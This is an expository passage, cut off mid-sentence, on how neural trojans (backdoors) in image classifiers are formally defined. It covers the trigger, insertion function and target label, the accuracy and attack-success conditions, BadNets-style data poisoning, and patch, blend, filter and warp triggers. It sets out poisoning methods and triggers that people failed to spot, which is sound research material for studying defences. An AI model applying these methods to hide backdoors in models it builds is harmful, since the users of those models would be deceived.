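# How a neural trojan is formally defined: trigger, insertion function and target label in classification networks

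## Classifiers, hidden behaviour and the need for a definition

A neural trojan, which many researchers call a backdoor, is behaviour that an attacker implants in a neural network to be activated by a particular pattern in the input, called the trigger. The network works as its user expects on ordinary inputs but gives the answer the attacker wants when an input contains the trigger. Most work on trojans concerns networks that sort images into categories. The usual example is a road-sign recogniser that identifies stop signs correctly but reports a speed limit when one has a certain sticker on it.

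### Classifiers and what a test measures

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x from an input space X and returns one of K labels. A common example in this literature is MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so x is a list of 784 brightness values. There is one label per digit, so K is 10. A neural network computes f in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, sums them and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per label, and f(x) is the label with the highest score.

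Nobody writes the weights by hand. In supervised learning a training algorithm finds them from training data, a list of inputs x₁, …, xₙ with their correct labels y₁, …, yₙ. A loss function L measures how far the network's scores for an input lie from its correct label. Writing F_θ(x) for the scores that a network with weights θ gives to x, the algorithm looks for

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(F_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

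In practice, training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the sum is low. The sum does not depend on why a label is right, so any feature that helps to predict the labels will lower the loss, including features that a person would dismiss as accidental. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, gives the example of a network that associates cows with the grass they usually stand on.

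Developers test how well the network has learned by holding back some labelled examples as test data (many papers say validation data) and measuring the share that it labels correctly. This share, called accuracy, describes how the network behaves on inputs like those in the test set, but it constrains the network's behaviour on other inputs very little. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, there are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible images of MNIST's size, and the MNIST test set has only 10,000. Most of the other possible images are noise, but some are legible digits with a speck in one corner.

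Two classifiers can agree on every test image and still behave differently on other inputs. If f is an accurate digit classifier, we can define a second classifier, g, that returns "seven" whenever the bottom-right pixel is bright and f(x) otherwise. If that pixel is dark in every test image, f and g give the same answers on the test set, so they have the same accuracy and testing on that data cannot distinguish them. The classifier g has a trojan, and the remaining question is whether an attacker can get an ordinary network, with an architecture somebody else has fixed, to compute something like g.

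### The BadNets attack

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that hidden behaviour is easy to implant by data poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the training set. They checked that the bottom-right corner is dark in the ordinary MNIST images. Then they copied a random fraction of the training images, added a bright pixel or a small bright pattern to that corner of each copy, gave the copies the false labels they wanted, and retrained a standard network on the enlarged set without changing its architecture. In some runs they had to change settings such as the step size before training would converge, which an outside trainer can do but someone who only supplies data cannot.

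The recipe works because of the loss function. Suppose an attacker adds 6,000 copies with a bright corner pixel to 60,000 clean images, draws the copies evenly from the ten digits, and labels all of them "seven". About 600 of the copies really are sevens. A network that responds only to shape will fail to match the labels of the other 5,400, and each error adds to the sum above. If the network also lets a bright corner override shape, it can match every label. Training pushes the weights towards this override, which doesn't increase the loss on clean images because they never have a bright corner.

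The 2017 results set the pattern for what followed. Gu and colleagues trained 90 networks, one for each way of having a digit misclassified as another. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over a normally trained network, whose accuracy was 99.5%. The networks failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Another attack shifted every digit to the next one up, with an average failure rate of 0.56%. Altered images making up a tenth of the training set were enough. When the researchers plotted the first-layer filters of the networks with the shifting attack, some seemed only to detect the trigger.

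They then used photographs of American traffic signs in three classes, which were stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were images of a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The three resulting networks labelled 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the marked stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the normally trained network. But in the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class separately might well have noticed. In a last test, Gu and colleagues stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

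The simplest way to poison a training set is to use false labels, but an attacker can also poison it without them. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) distinguishes "dirty-label" attacks such as BadNets from "clean-label" attacks, in which the altered examples keep their original labels and so do not look obviously wrong to someone inspecting the data.

### Who could implant a trojan

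The attacker needs some control over how the network is made. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) lists three usual opportunities: a third party supplies the training data, does the training, or publishes a finished model that the user downloads.

A data supplier may be a company that collects or annotates images, but it can also be a stranger. Reese and colleagues describe how large image collections are sometimes spread across many web domains, some of which expire and go up for sale. Whoever buys an expired domain can serve altered images to every developer who still fetches data from it.

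An outside trainer has more freedom. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the user sends the trainer a network architecture and training data and gets weights back. The user does not fully trust the trainer and accepts the network only if its accuracy on private test data reaches a target a*. The trainer can poison the data, change the training settings or write weights directly. The trainer does not need to see the test data, because a network like g passes this check on any data without the trigger.

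Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, the most popular repository of ready-made networks in 2017. One network did not match its published checksum, a short fingerprint that lets users verify a download. It had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that somebody had updated the file and forgotten to update the checksum. Retraining a downloaded network for a new task does not reliably remove a trojan. When they adapted a trojaned classifier of American traffic signs to Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. For a normally trained network adapted in the same way, the trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

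Reese and colleagues add insiders to the list, since an employee already has access to the data and the weights. Whoever implants the trojan, someone must later present the trigger to the network. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) identify backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control over both training data and test inputs. This may partly explain why the threat has remained mostly experimental. In January 2026 Reese and colleagues reported that hidden triggers were not then turning up in the wild, and that most public cases of model poisoning were academic demonstrations or fairly crude attempts, but they did not take this as a guarantee for the future.

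### Origin of the idea and its names

Geigel (2013) described a "neural network Trojan" that was closer to ordinary malware than to the present form of the attack. He trained a network on a compromised dataset and modified the surrounding program code, so that the weights also encoded a malicious payload. A specific input made the program interpret the stored data as that payload. The present form, in which the harm is a wrong label, dates from 2017, when Gu and colleagues described a "backdoored neural network, or BadNet". In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) named the attack after hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a circuit that make it malfunction only under rare conditions. Their attacker was a vendor who sells a trained network as a component. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) credit the first demonstrations to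 Geigel, to BadNets and to a 2017 paper by Chen and colleagues, who blended the trigger into the whole image instead of stamping it on one spot.

"Trojan" and "backdoor" have meant the same thing ever since, and the choice between them mostly reflects habit. In their glossary, Vassilev and colleagues define a trojan as a malicious modification to a model, but they also allow the word to mean "backdoor pattern", which they define as a change to a data sample. From here on, "trojan" means the behaviour in the network, and "trigger" means the pattern that activates it.

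### What "misbehaves when triggered" leaves open

In the informal definition given by Reese and colleagues, a trojan causes a network to behave in a specific way when it encounters a specific trigger. They also point out a problem with it. A network that consistently gets one category wrong may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained. A network may also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs modified after training to exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. From the outside, a patch that exploits such a weakness looks much like a trigger. False alarms of this kind were a problem throughout TrojAI, and its test team tried to train networks that were both accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so that the planted trojans would stand out.

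Part of the difficulty is that the phrase does not specify which inputs count as triggered. Geigel's trigger was a particular input. For Liu and colleagues, it was any member of a separate family of images. They used the digit 4 printed in computer fonts and trained ten networks, each of which gave printed fours a different label. The trojans activated on 99.2% of printed fours, and accuracy on handwritten digits was 97.77%, against 97.97% without a trojan. A printed four is a complete image rather than an altered handwritten digit, so there is no clean version to compare it with. Gu and colleagues wrote the trigger as a property P, with P(x) = 1 if the input x contains it and 0 if not. An image that has a bright corner by chance would then count as triggered.

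They also put their requirement into symbols. For every x with P(x) = 1, the trojaned network must output the attacker's label l(x), and l(x) must differ from the output of an honestly trained network. Read strictly, this condition excludes both of the attacks it was meant to describe, because the attack that shifted each digit up by one failed on 0.56% of triggered images, and the yellow-square attack on traffic signs failed on nearly one stop sign in ten. Some threshold has to replace "every", and the choice is partly a convention. For a competition held in 2022, Mazeika and colleagues accepted a trojan only if it succeeded on more than 97% of triggered test images. None of the three traffic-sign networks would have met that threshold on stop signs.

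Comparison with an honestly trained network is complicated because triggers cause some errors even where there is no trojan. When Gu and colleagues put the yellow square on signs, the accuracy of their normally trained network dropped from 90.0% to 82.0%. A definition that counts every wrong answer on a marked sign would include those errors, although they have nothing to do with an attacker. The buyer of a network also usually has no clean one to compare it with. Liu and colleagues contrasted this with the testing of a suspect chip, where a trusted "golden" chip may be available as a reference.

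*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) described the field's first definition of a backdoor as still informal. Current papers tend to be more exact. Both *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* and *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) start with a function that inserts the trigger into a clean input and a target label that the network should then return. When the trigger is defined separately, an attack specification has three parts: the trigger, the insertion function and the target label.

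## The three parts and the two conditions

Suppose an attacker wants a digit classifier to answer "eight" whenever an image has a certain pattern in its lower right corner. The images are the 28 by 28 grey images of MNIST, with brightness scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white. The pattern is a block of 3 by 3 pixels, each either black or white, for example

$$t = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

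which looks like a small white "x". The attacker overwrites the nine corner pixels with the values in t and leaves the other 775 pixels alone. A person would still read a handwritten three with this block in its corner as a three, but the attacker wants the network to label it 8.

The block is the trigger t. The overwriting rule is the insertion function A, which takes a clean image x and a trigger t and returns the triggered image A(x, t). The target label y* is 8. Together they make up the attack specification (t, A, y*). Writing X for the set of possible inputs, T for the set of possible triggers and Y for the set of labels, we have

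$$t \in T, \qquad A : X \times T \to X, \qquad y^* \in Y.$$

Triggers can come from a different set than the network's inputs. In the digit example, X contains images of 784 pixels, while T contains the 2⁹ = 512 possible nine-pixel blocks. The output of A must be an input, since the network has to process it.

### When a network satisfies the specification

A specification describes an attack and can be written before any network exists. The term comes from a competition by Mazeika and colleagues, who gave entrants 200 attack specifications, each naming a trigger and a target label. Entrants had to train one network for each specification, using any procedure, and a server checked the results. If an attempt fails, the specification is unchanged, but the network does not satisfy it.

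Two conditions determine whether a network f does satisfy it. They use a data distribution D, the probability distribution from which clean inputs and their correct labels (x, y) come. They also use a comparable clean network f₀, which has the same architecture as f and the same training procedure, but learned from data that nobody had tampered with. For two small tolerances ε₁ and ε₂, the conditions are

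$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x) = y\big] \;\ge\; \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f_0(x) = y\big] - \varepsilon_1 \qquad \text{(clean accuracy)}$$

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(A(x,t)) = y^* \,\big|\, y \ne y^*\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \varepsilon_2 \qquad \text{(attack success)}$$

The vertical bar restricts the second probability to inputs whose correct label is not the target. The left-hand side of that line is the attack success rate, or ASR.

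Suppose a test set has 1,000 images of each digit. If f₀ labels 9,950 of the 10,000 images correctly and f labels 9,935 correctly, f's accuracy is 0.15 percentage points lower, so it meets the clean-accuracy condition for any ε₁ of at least 0.0015. To measure attack success, we put the block on the 9,000 images that are not eights. If f labels 8,820 of them "eight", its ASR is 98%, and it meets the attack-success condition for any ε₂ of at least 0.02.

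Neither condition is enough by itself. The clean network f₀ meets the clean-accuracy condition perfectly, but its ASR is close to zero because it nearly always reads a three with a block in the corner as a three. A broken network that answers "eight" to every image has an ASR of 100% for every trigger, but its clean accuracy is 10%, so even a casual test would reveal the fault, and it has no hidden behaviour. A classifier meets both conditions with tolerances of zero if it returns 8 when the nine corner pixels match t and returns f₀(x) otherwise, provided that the pattern never occurs in the corner of a clean image.

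The two conditions need some tolerance when applied to trained networks. The 90 single-pixel digit networks of Gu and colleagues would meet them with ε₁ = 0.0017 and ε₂ = 0.0009, if we count success only on images of the one digit that each attack was meant to change. The tolerances trade off against each other. When they increased the share of triggered images in the training set, Gu and colleagues found that the network failed on fewer triggered images but made more errors on clean ones.

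The attack-success condition excludes images of the target class because an eight with a block in its corner should be labeled 8 anyway. If a tenth of the images were eights and we counted them, a clean network would appear to have an ASR of about 10%. Including them matters much less for a strong attack. If the network labels all the eights correctly, an ASR of 97% over all images corresponds to 96.7% over the others.

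The attacker fixes t first, and the probability is then over images, so one trigger has to work on nearly all of them. Finding a separate block for each image that changes its label would be much easier. Such a block could exist for every image even if no single block works on more than a few.

### The version of Chen and colleagues

The three-part description of an attack goes back to Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They studied face recognition, where an attacker might want a badge system to mistake him for an employee with access to more rooms. Their attacker has a target label, a "backdoor key" k and a "backdoor-instance-generation function" Σ. Unlike an insertion function, Σ takes only the key and returns a set of inputs Σ(k), all of which the attacker wants the network to give the target label.

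They defined it this way because they had two kinds of key in mind. A key could be a single photograph, say of the attacker's own face. Then Σ(k) contains that photograph and slightly noisy copies of it, with each colour value shifted by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255, to imitate the differences between cameras. There is no clean image into which anyone inserts anything. A key could also be a pattern, such as a pair of glasses, that can go on any face. Only for this case did Chen and colleagues introduce a "pattern-injection function" Π, which takes a key and a benign image and returns the combined image. The form (t, A, y*) corresponds to the pattern case, with t = k and A(x, t) = Π(k, x). The set of triggered inputs is then

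$$\Sigma(k) = \{\Pi(k, x) : x \in X\}.$$

The roles of Σ and Π are easy to confuse. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) repeats the 2017 triple with the same symbols but describes Σ as a function that injects the pattern into the dataset, which is closer to the role of Π.

Both conditions also have counterparts in the 2017 paper. Chen and colleagues wanted a high probability of the target label on Σ(k), giving "more than 90%" as an example, and a test accuracy similar to that of a network trained on clean data. Because security systems often reject uncertain matches, they counted a prediction only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85. They also measured how often a wrong key produced the target label, which should never happen. Neither of the two conditions above covers this, and it comes up again under specificity.

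Chen and colleagues used about 600,000 images of 1,283 people in their experiments. Five poisoned examples were enough to implant a single-photograph key, and around 50 implanted a pattern key with a success rate above 90%. One of the pattern attacks shows why the specification should describe the trigger as the attacker will use it, rather than as it appeared in training. They added 57 training images with a pair of purple sunglasses mixed in at 20% strength, so that a person would be unlikely to notice them. At test time they used the sunglasses at full strength, as if somebody were really wearing them, and the success rate was still above 90%. The A in the attack-success condition is the full-strength version. The specification doesn't depend on how the network came to respond to the trigger, so an attacker who wrote the weights directly could satisfy it without any poisoned images.

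### Accuracy compared with what, and success on which images

Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, gave a definition with two tolerances that looks very similar to the one above. A trojan trigger is a vector δ of the same dimension as the input, and x ⊕ δ is the input with the trigger injected. For a target label ỹ, they required

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[F(x) = y] \ge 1 - \varepsilon_1 \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[F(x \oplus \delta) = \tilde{y}] \ge 1 - \varepsilon_2.$$

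Here the clean accuracy has to be high in absolute terms, because the formula doesn't compare it with that of a clean network. This makes little difference for MNIST, where a normally trained network makes very few errors, but it matters for harder data. The opening example in *MISA* is the BadNets traffic-sign network with the yellow square. To include it, ε₁ has to be about 0.11, which is not small. But nearly all of that error comes from the task itself, and the network's clean accuracy is only 0.7 percentage points below that of a normally trained network.

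An absolute threshold is more practical for a buyer, who can check it without a clean network. Gu and colleagues suggested that the buyer's threshold a* could come from knowledge of the task, a service agreement or a simpler model that the buyer had trained in-house. The relative form suits research better, because researchers can train clean networks and want to know how much the trojan reduces accuracy. It still requires some judgement, because clean networks vary from one training run to the next. Some of the trojaned digit networks were up to 0.05 percentage points more accurate than the clean baseline.

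The other difference is that Kiourti and colleagues took the success probability over all of D, including the target class. Their own detection algorithm excludes that class when it tests a candidate trigger. It inserts the candidate into 100 clean images that do not already have the suspected target label and counts how many change to that label. Recent papers also differ. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, exclude the target class, as the attack-success condition above does. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, define the ASR as the fraction of triggered test inputs that get the target label, with no exclusion. A reader comparing low success rates from different papers, such as those that remain after a defence has mostly removed a trojan, needs to know which definition each paper used.

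Some current definitions have no tolerances. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* requires the correct label on every clean image and the target label on every triggered one. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* uses the same two equalities but applies the second only to "eligible" triggered inputs, which allows for attacks on selected classes. Like the original BadNets requirement, both definitions are too strict for almost any trained network to meet, so they are more useful as statements of the attacker's goal.

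### The trigger must not change the correct answer

A classifier can satisfy both conditions without containing a trojan. Suppose the target label is 8, and the insertion function ignores x and returns a clear picture of an eight. An ordinary digit classifier will label that picture 8, so it satisfies the specification with an ASR of 100%.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, closed this loophole for classifiers with two labels in a theoretical treatment. They called the map from a clean input to its triggered version a "patch function", and required that it not change the correct label, except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero. The patch may still be visible. The requirement restricts the specification rather than the network, because it concerns only inputs and their correct labels. The digit example meets it because a block in the corner does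 not turn a three into an eight. The single-photograph attack of Chen and colleagues does not meet it, because its inputs are pictures of the attacker whatever face we start from.

A very small case of their linear setting shows all the parts working together. Let each input be a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂). The correct label is the sign of x₁, which lies between −1 and 1 and is never zero, and in clean data x₂ is always 0. The attacker chooses the trigger t = (0, 1), inserts it by addition, and wants the label +1. Consider the classifier

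$$f(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x_1 + 2x_2).$$

On clean data the second term is zero, so f is always right. On a triggered input the sum is x₁ + 2, which is always positive, so f always returns +1. Adding t does not change x₁, so the correct label stays the same. Both conditions hold with ε₁ = ε₂ = 0. The attack works because clean data never use the second coordinate, just as clean MNIST images never use the dark corner. Manoj and Blum proved that in settings like this one, given enough clean and poisoned examples, a learner that minimises its training error will, with high probability, produce a classifier that the attacker can exploit.

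### When the whole map is the trigger

Researchers do not agree on what the word "trigger" refers to. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on defences, write a triggered input as φ(x, t), with the trigger t separate from the function φ that applies it. Arazzi and Nocera use the same form. But in March 2026 Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, gave the name "trigger" to the entire map π from an input to its triggered version. Writing r for the limit on distance, their Definition 1 has two requirements:

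$$d(\pi(x), x) \le r, \qquad \Pr[f(\pi(x)) = y^*] \ge 1 - \varepsilon_2.$$

The distance d limits how far the trigger may move an input. This serves a similar purpose to Manoj and Blum's requirement, because a small change will usually leave the correct label unchanged. Whether a change is small depends on which distance is used. In the digit example, the block turns five black pixels white. If d counts changed pixels, the distance is 5 out of a maximum of 784. If d is the ordinary Euclidean distance, it is √5, or about 2.2, out of a maximum of 28. But if d is the largest change to any single pixel, the distance is 1, which is the maximum, so any bound that allows the block also allows every other change. Abad and colleagues illustrate their definition with a pattern blended faintly into the whole image, for which the largest-change distance works well. They acknowledge that for some attacks,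 such as slight warping of the image, it is not always possible to say under which distance the change is small.

Definition 1 also makes the trigger depend on the network. The block in the digit example is not a trigger until some network responds to it, and if the training fails, the attack never had a trigger. A small change that fools a clean network counts as a trigger even though nobody planted it. And since the definition has no clean-accuracy condition, the map that leaves every image unchanged is a trigger for the broken network that always outputs "eight", with a distance of zero and a success rate of 100%. Abad and colleagues do require the network to perform well on clean data elsewhere in the paper, as one of the aims of an attack and as part of a separate assumption about robustness, so the gap is in their definition of a trigger and not in their account of trojans as a whole.

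They looked for ways to activate a trojan other than the one its creator had used. Their method computes a different change for each image, so there is no single block or sticker to call t, and it is natural to define the map instead.

### What the separation makes possible

For many other questions it is better to keep t and A apart. If we fix A as the rule that overwrites the lower right corner, there are exactly 512 specifications with target label 8, one for each block, and we can go through them all. For a given network, the success rate becomes a function of the trigger:

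$$S_f(t) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(A(x,t)) = y^* \,\big|\, y \ne y^*\big].$$

The all-black block, one of the 512, is useless to the attacker if the corner of every clean image is completely black. Inserting it changes nothing, so A(x, t) = x, and a network that met the attack-success condition would have to classify nearly every clean image as an eight. With ten equally common digits, its clean accuracy could be at most 0.1 + 0.9ε₂, or 12.7% for ε₂ = 0.03, so it could not also be a good classifier.

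The other 511 blocks let us distinguish networks that would otherwise look the same. One classifier might return 8 only if the corner matches the white "x" exactly, while another might return 8 if any corner pixel is white. Both behave like f₀ on clean images, and both have an ASR of 100% for the "x". But S_f(t) is high for only one block in the first classifier, while the second satisfies all 511 specifications.

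Separate triggers are also easy to compare. Two blocks that differ in one pixel produce triggered images that differ in that same pixel, whatever digit we start from, while two whole maps may agree on one image and differ completely on the next. Finally, we can put a probability distribution on the triggers, for instance by tossing a fair coin for each of the nine pixels, which gives every block a probability of 1/512. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be for whole maps. There are N^N maps from a set of N images to itself, and for images of MNIST's size N is about 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

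The separation is still partly a matter of convention, because different pairs (t, A) can produce the same map. Instead of a 3 by 3 block, the trigger could be a full 28 by 28 image with the "x" in its corner, with an insertion function that copies only the nine corner pixels. The trigger could also be the negative of the "x", with an insertion function that inverts the colours before writing them. Or the pattern could be part of the insertion function, as in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, so that there is no separate t to vary. The triggered images are identical in each case, and the network receives only A(x, t), so no test of the network can determine which description its attacker had in mind.

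The choice still affects any statement about varying the trigger. With the 28 by 28 version, two triggers can differ in 775 pixels and have the same effect, and a random trigger will nearly always have shades of grey in the corner where the original had only black and white. Anyone who recovers the negative of the "x" from a network and pastes it in without inverting it will test the wrong pattern. A trigger is therefore only meaningful together with the function that inserts it.

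## How a trigger is put into an input

In the digit example, the insertion function overwrites nine pixels in a corner. An attacker can also fade a picture into the whole image, add faint noise, tint the colours, bend the image slightly, or wear sunglasses. When the trigger t is a patch, it is a picture that exists independently of any image it goes into. With some of the other methods, it is harder to say what t is.

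### Patches

A patch replaces some pixels and leaves the rest alone. To write this for any shape and position, let t be an image as large as x, and let m be a mask with one number per pixel, which is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. Writing ⊙ for multiplication pixel by pixel, we have

$$A(x, t) = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot t.$$

The first term is zero where m is 1, and the second is zero where m is 0. If m is 1 and the trigger value is 1.0, a pixel with brightness 0.20 becomes 1.0, as does a pixel of any other brightness. A patch therefore erases the pixel values it covers, and nobody can recover them from the triggered image.

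The mask specifies the trigger's shape and position, and it can be defined as part of either t or A. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) write the BadNets trigger as a pair t = (m, p) of a mask and a pattern, so moving the square to another corner makes it a different trigger. If the mask is part of A instead, moving the square changes the insertion function and leaves the trigger the same. For the glasses that Chen and colleagues put on faces, the trigger picture determines the mask, because the face shows through wherever the picture is transparent.

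### Blends and partly transparent patches

A blend mixes a whole picture into the image with a weight α between 0 and 1:

$$A(x, t) = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha t.$$

With α = 0.1, the pixel of brightness 0.20 under a trigger value of 1.0 becomes 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28. We can find the largest possible change by subtracting x from both sides:

$$A(x, t) - x = \alpha\,(t - x).$$

Both t and x lie between 0 and 1 at every pixel, so they differ by at most 1, and no pixel changes by more than α. A pixel changes by the full α only if it is black under a white part of the trigger or white under a black part. The bound holds for every picture t, so the attacker can choose any picture and control its visibility with α alone. If α is below 1, anyone who knows t and α can also recover the original image, apart from rounding, as x = (A(x, t) − αt)/(1 − α).

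Chen and colleagues blended either a Hello Kitty cartoon or an image of random noise into photographs of faces. They could give the noise a higher weight, α, than the cartoon before people would notice it. With 115 poisoned examples, the attack's success rate could exceed 80%, and it rose with the α used during the attack. A blend changes every pixel, which someone standing in front of a camera cannot do, so they also tried glasses.

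Patches and blends are special cases of one formula:

$$A(x, t) = x + \alpha\, m \odot (t - x).$$

Setting α = 1 gives a patch, and a mask of all ones gives a blend. A glasses-shaped mask gives the faint sunglasses of Chen and colleagues at α = 0.2 and the solid ones at α = 1. If the mask may also take values between 0 and 1, α is unnecessary, because αm is itself a mask.

Published versions of this formula use conflicting conventions. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, which introduced the detector MNTD, write

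$$x' = (1 - m) \cdot x + m \cdot \big((1 - \alpha)\,t + \alpha x\big),$$

where α is the share of the original image that remains. Pang, Zhang and colleagues, in *TROJANZOO*, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences, write

$$x \oplus r = (1 - m) \odot \big[(1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\, p(x)\big] + m \odot x,$$

where r is the trigger, p(x) is its pattern and α is the pattern's share. Both papers call α the transparency. With α = 0.1, a pixel of 0.20 under a trigger value of 1.0 becomes 0.92 in the MNTD formula and 0.28 in the *TROJANZOO* one. The masks are reversed too, so a mask of all ones puts the trigger everywhere in MNTD and nowhere in *TROJANZOO*. Anyone who copies settings from one paper into the other's software will get a different attack.

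Xu and colleagues trained 256 networks with each type of trigger for each of several tasks. The patches were squares of 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels, and the blended triggers had weights of 0.05 to 0.2. On MNIST the average success rates were almost equal, at 99.76% for patches and 99.68% for blends. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the rates were 99.65% for patches and 89.92% for blends. A faint pattern is probably harder to detect in a varied photograph than in an image of a digit on a black background.

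### Additive noise

An attacker can also add the trigger to the image. Now t contains brightness changes, which may be negative, and the sum has to be clipped so that it stays between 0 and 1:

$$A(x, t)_i = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; x_i + t_i)\big).$$

Here i numbers the pixels. A trigger value of 0.10 turns a pixel value of 0.20 into 0.30, but it turns 0.95 into 1.0 instead of 1.05 because the sum is clipped. Kiourti and colleagues give the formula for this family without clipping, as x_i + δ_i. Taken literally, this formula can produce values that no image file can hold, in which case the output of A is not in X.

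If every trigger value is between −ε and ε, no pixel changes by more than ε. Clipping can only make the change smaller, because x_i was already within the valid range. Without clipping, the same noise would make the same change to every image, whereas the change made by a blend always depends on x. With clipping, the change made by noise also depends slightly on x. For example, most of an MNIST image is completely black, and clipping removes the negative noise values there.

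### Colour filters

The TrojAI programme also used triggers that change the colours of the whole image, for instance by giving it a sepia tone. Reese and colleagues report that the programme called these "instagram-triggers", and that they do not fit the assumption, behind many detection methods, that a trigger is a compact patch to search for.

A brown tint shows why a filter does not fit the formulas above. The filter replaces the red, green and blue values of each pixel with (1.2s, s, 0.8s), where s is their average, and clips any result above 1 to 1. A blue pixel (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) has an average of 0.4 and becomes (0.48, 0.40, 0.32). A grey pixel (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) becomes the same brown. The blue value falls by 0.58 in the first case and by 0.08 in the second, so adding a fixed pattern to every image cannot produce the tint. A blend cannot produce it either, because the new blue value in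 a blend depends only on the old blue value, while in the tint it also depends on red and green.

Here t consists only of the filter's settings, the three numbers 1.2, 1 and 0.8. Kiourti and colleagues include Instagram filters among their three types of trigger, although a filter has no vector δ, which their definition requires.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, found a way to keep the patch formula. They convert the image to another representation with an invertible function φ, insert a patch there, and convert the result back:

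$$A(x, t) = \varphi^{-1}\big((1 - m) \odot \varphi(x) + m \odot t\big).$$

If φ changes nothing, this is an ordinary patch. For the brown tint, φ can describe each pixel by its average brightness and the red and green shares of its total. This works for any pixel that is not completely black. The mask is 0 for the brightness, which stays unchanged, and 1 for the two shares, which the trigger sets to 0.40 and 0.33. Converting back gives (1.2s, s, 0.8s), as before. In this representation, t is again the same for every image.

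Wang and colleagues use the formula to cover patches, blends, filters, warps and even a reduction in the number of colour levels, but they do so by moving most of the description into φ. A reader cannot interpret the numbers 0.40 and 0.33 without knowing which representation they belong to, and two attacks with the same m and t can look completely different if φ differs.

### Warps

A warp moves the contents of an image around. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, write the triggered image as W(x, M), where M is a warping field that contains a small displacement for every pixel position. To find the new value at position p, the function W reads the old image at the displaced position:

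$$A(x, M)(p) = x\big(p + M(p)\big).$$

If that position falls between pixels, W averages the neighbouring values, giving nearer pixels more weight. For example, if a row of four pixels has values 1, 1, 0, 0 and the displacement is half a pixel to the right, the second pixel becomes 0.5, halfway between 1 and 0, and the others stay the same. The same displacement would not change a row of equal pixels.

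The warping field takes the place of t. It is a separate object that the attacker fixes once and applies to every image, but it contains displacements instead of brightness values, so the trigger is not itself a picture. To make the field, Nguyen and Tran drew random displacements for a grid of 4 by 4 control points, scaled them to a chosen strength and interpolated smoothly between them. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, 32 random numbers determine all 2,048 values in the field. The attack's success rate was at least 98.78% on each of four datasets, and 96% when they showed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone.

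People had trouble seeing the warps. Nguyen and Tran explained the attack to 40 people and asked them to sort 25 traffic-sign images and 25 altered copies into genuine and altered. For warps, 28% of the answers were wrong, compared with at most 7.7% for each of four older kinds of trigger, including patches and blends. The participants judged 38.6% of the warped images genuine, while guessing would give 50%.

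Nguyen and Tran rejected simpler geometric changes, such as shifting or rotating the whole image, because the result could be identical to a clean photograph of the same scene from another angle. A classifier would then have to give the same image both the attacker's target label and its label in the clean data, which is impossible.

Researchers commonly divide triggers, as Abad and colleagues do, into static ones, which are the same for every input, and dynamic ones, which vary. This distinction depends on what we call the trigger. A warp is static if the trigger is the warping field M, which is the same for every image, but dynamic if the trigger is the resulting change in pixels, which differs from image to image.

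### Triggers computed from the input

In their attack of 2020, Nguyen and Tran gave every image a trigger of its own. A second neural network g, the generator, receives the clean image and produces a trigger for it, and the usual patch formula then inserts this trigger:

$$t = g(x), \qquad \text{triggered input} = A\big(x, g(x)\big).$$

They trained the generator and the classifier together. Their Definition 1 calls an attack "input-aware" if the trigger is a function of the input, but this does not exclude ordinary patches, since a function may return the same pattern for every x. A further condition does, by requiring some ε > 0 with

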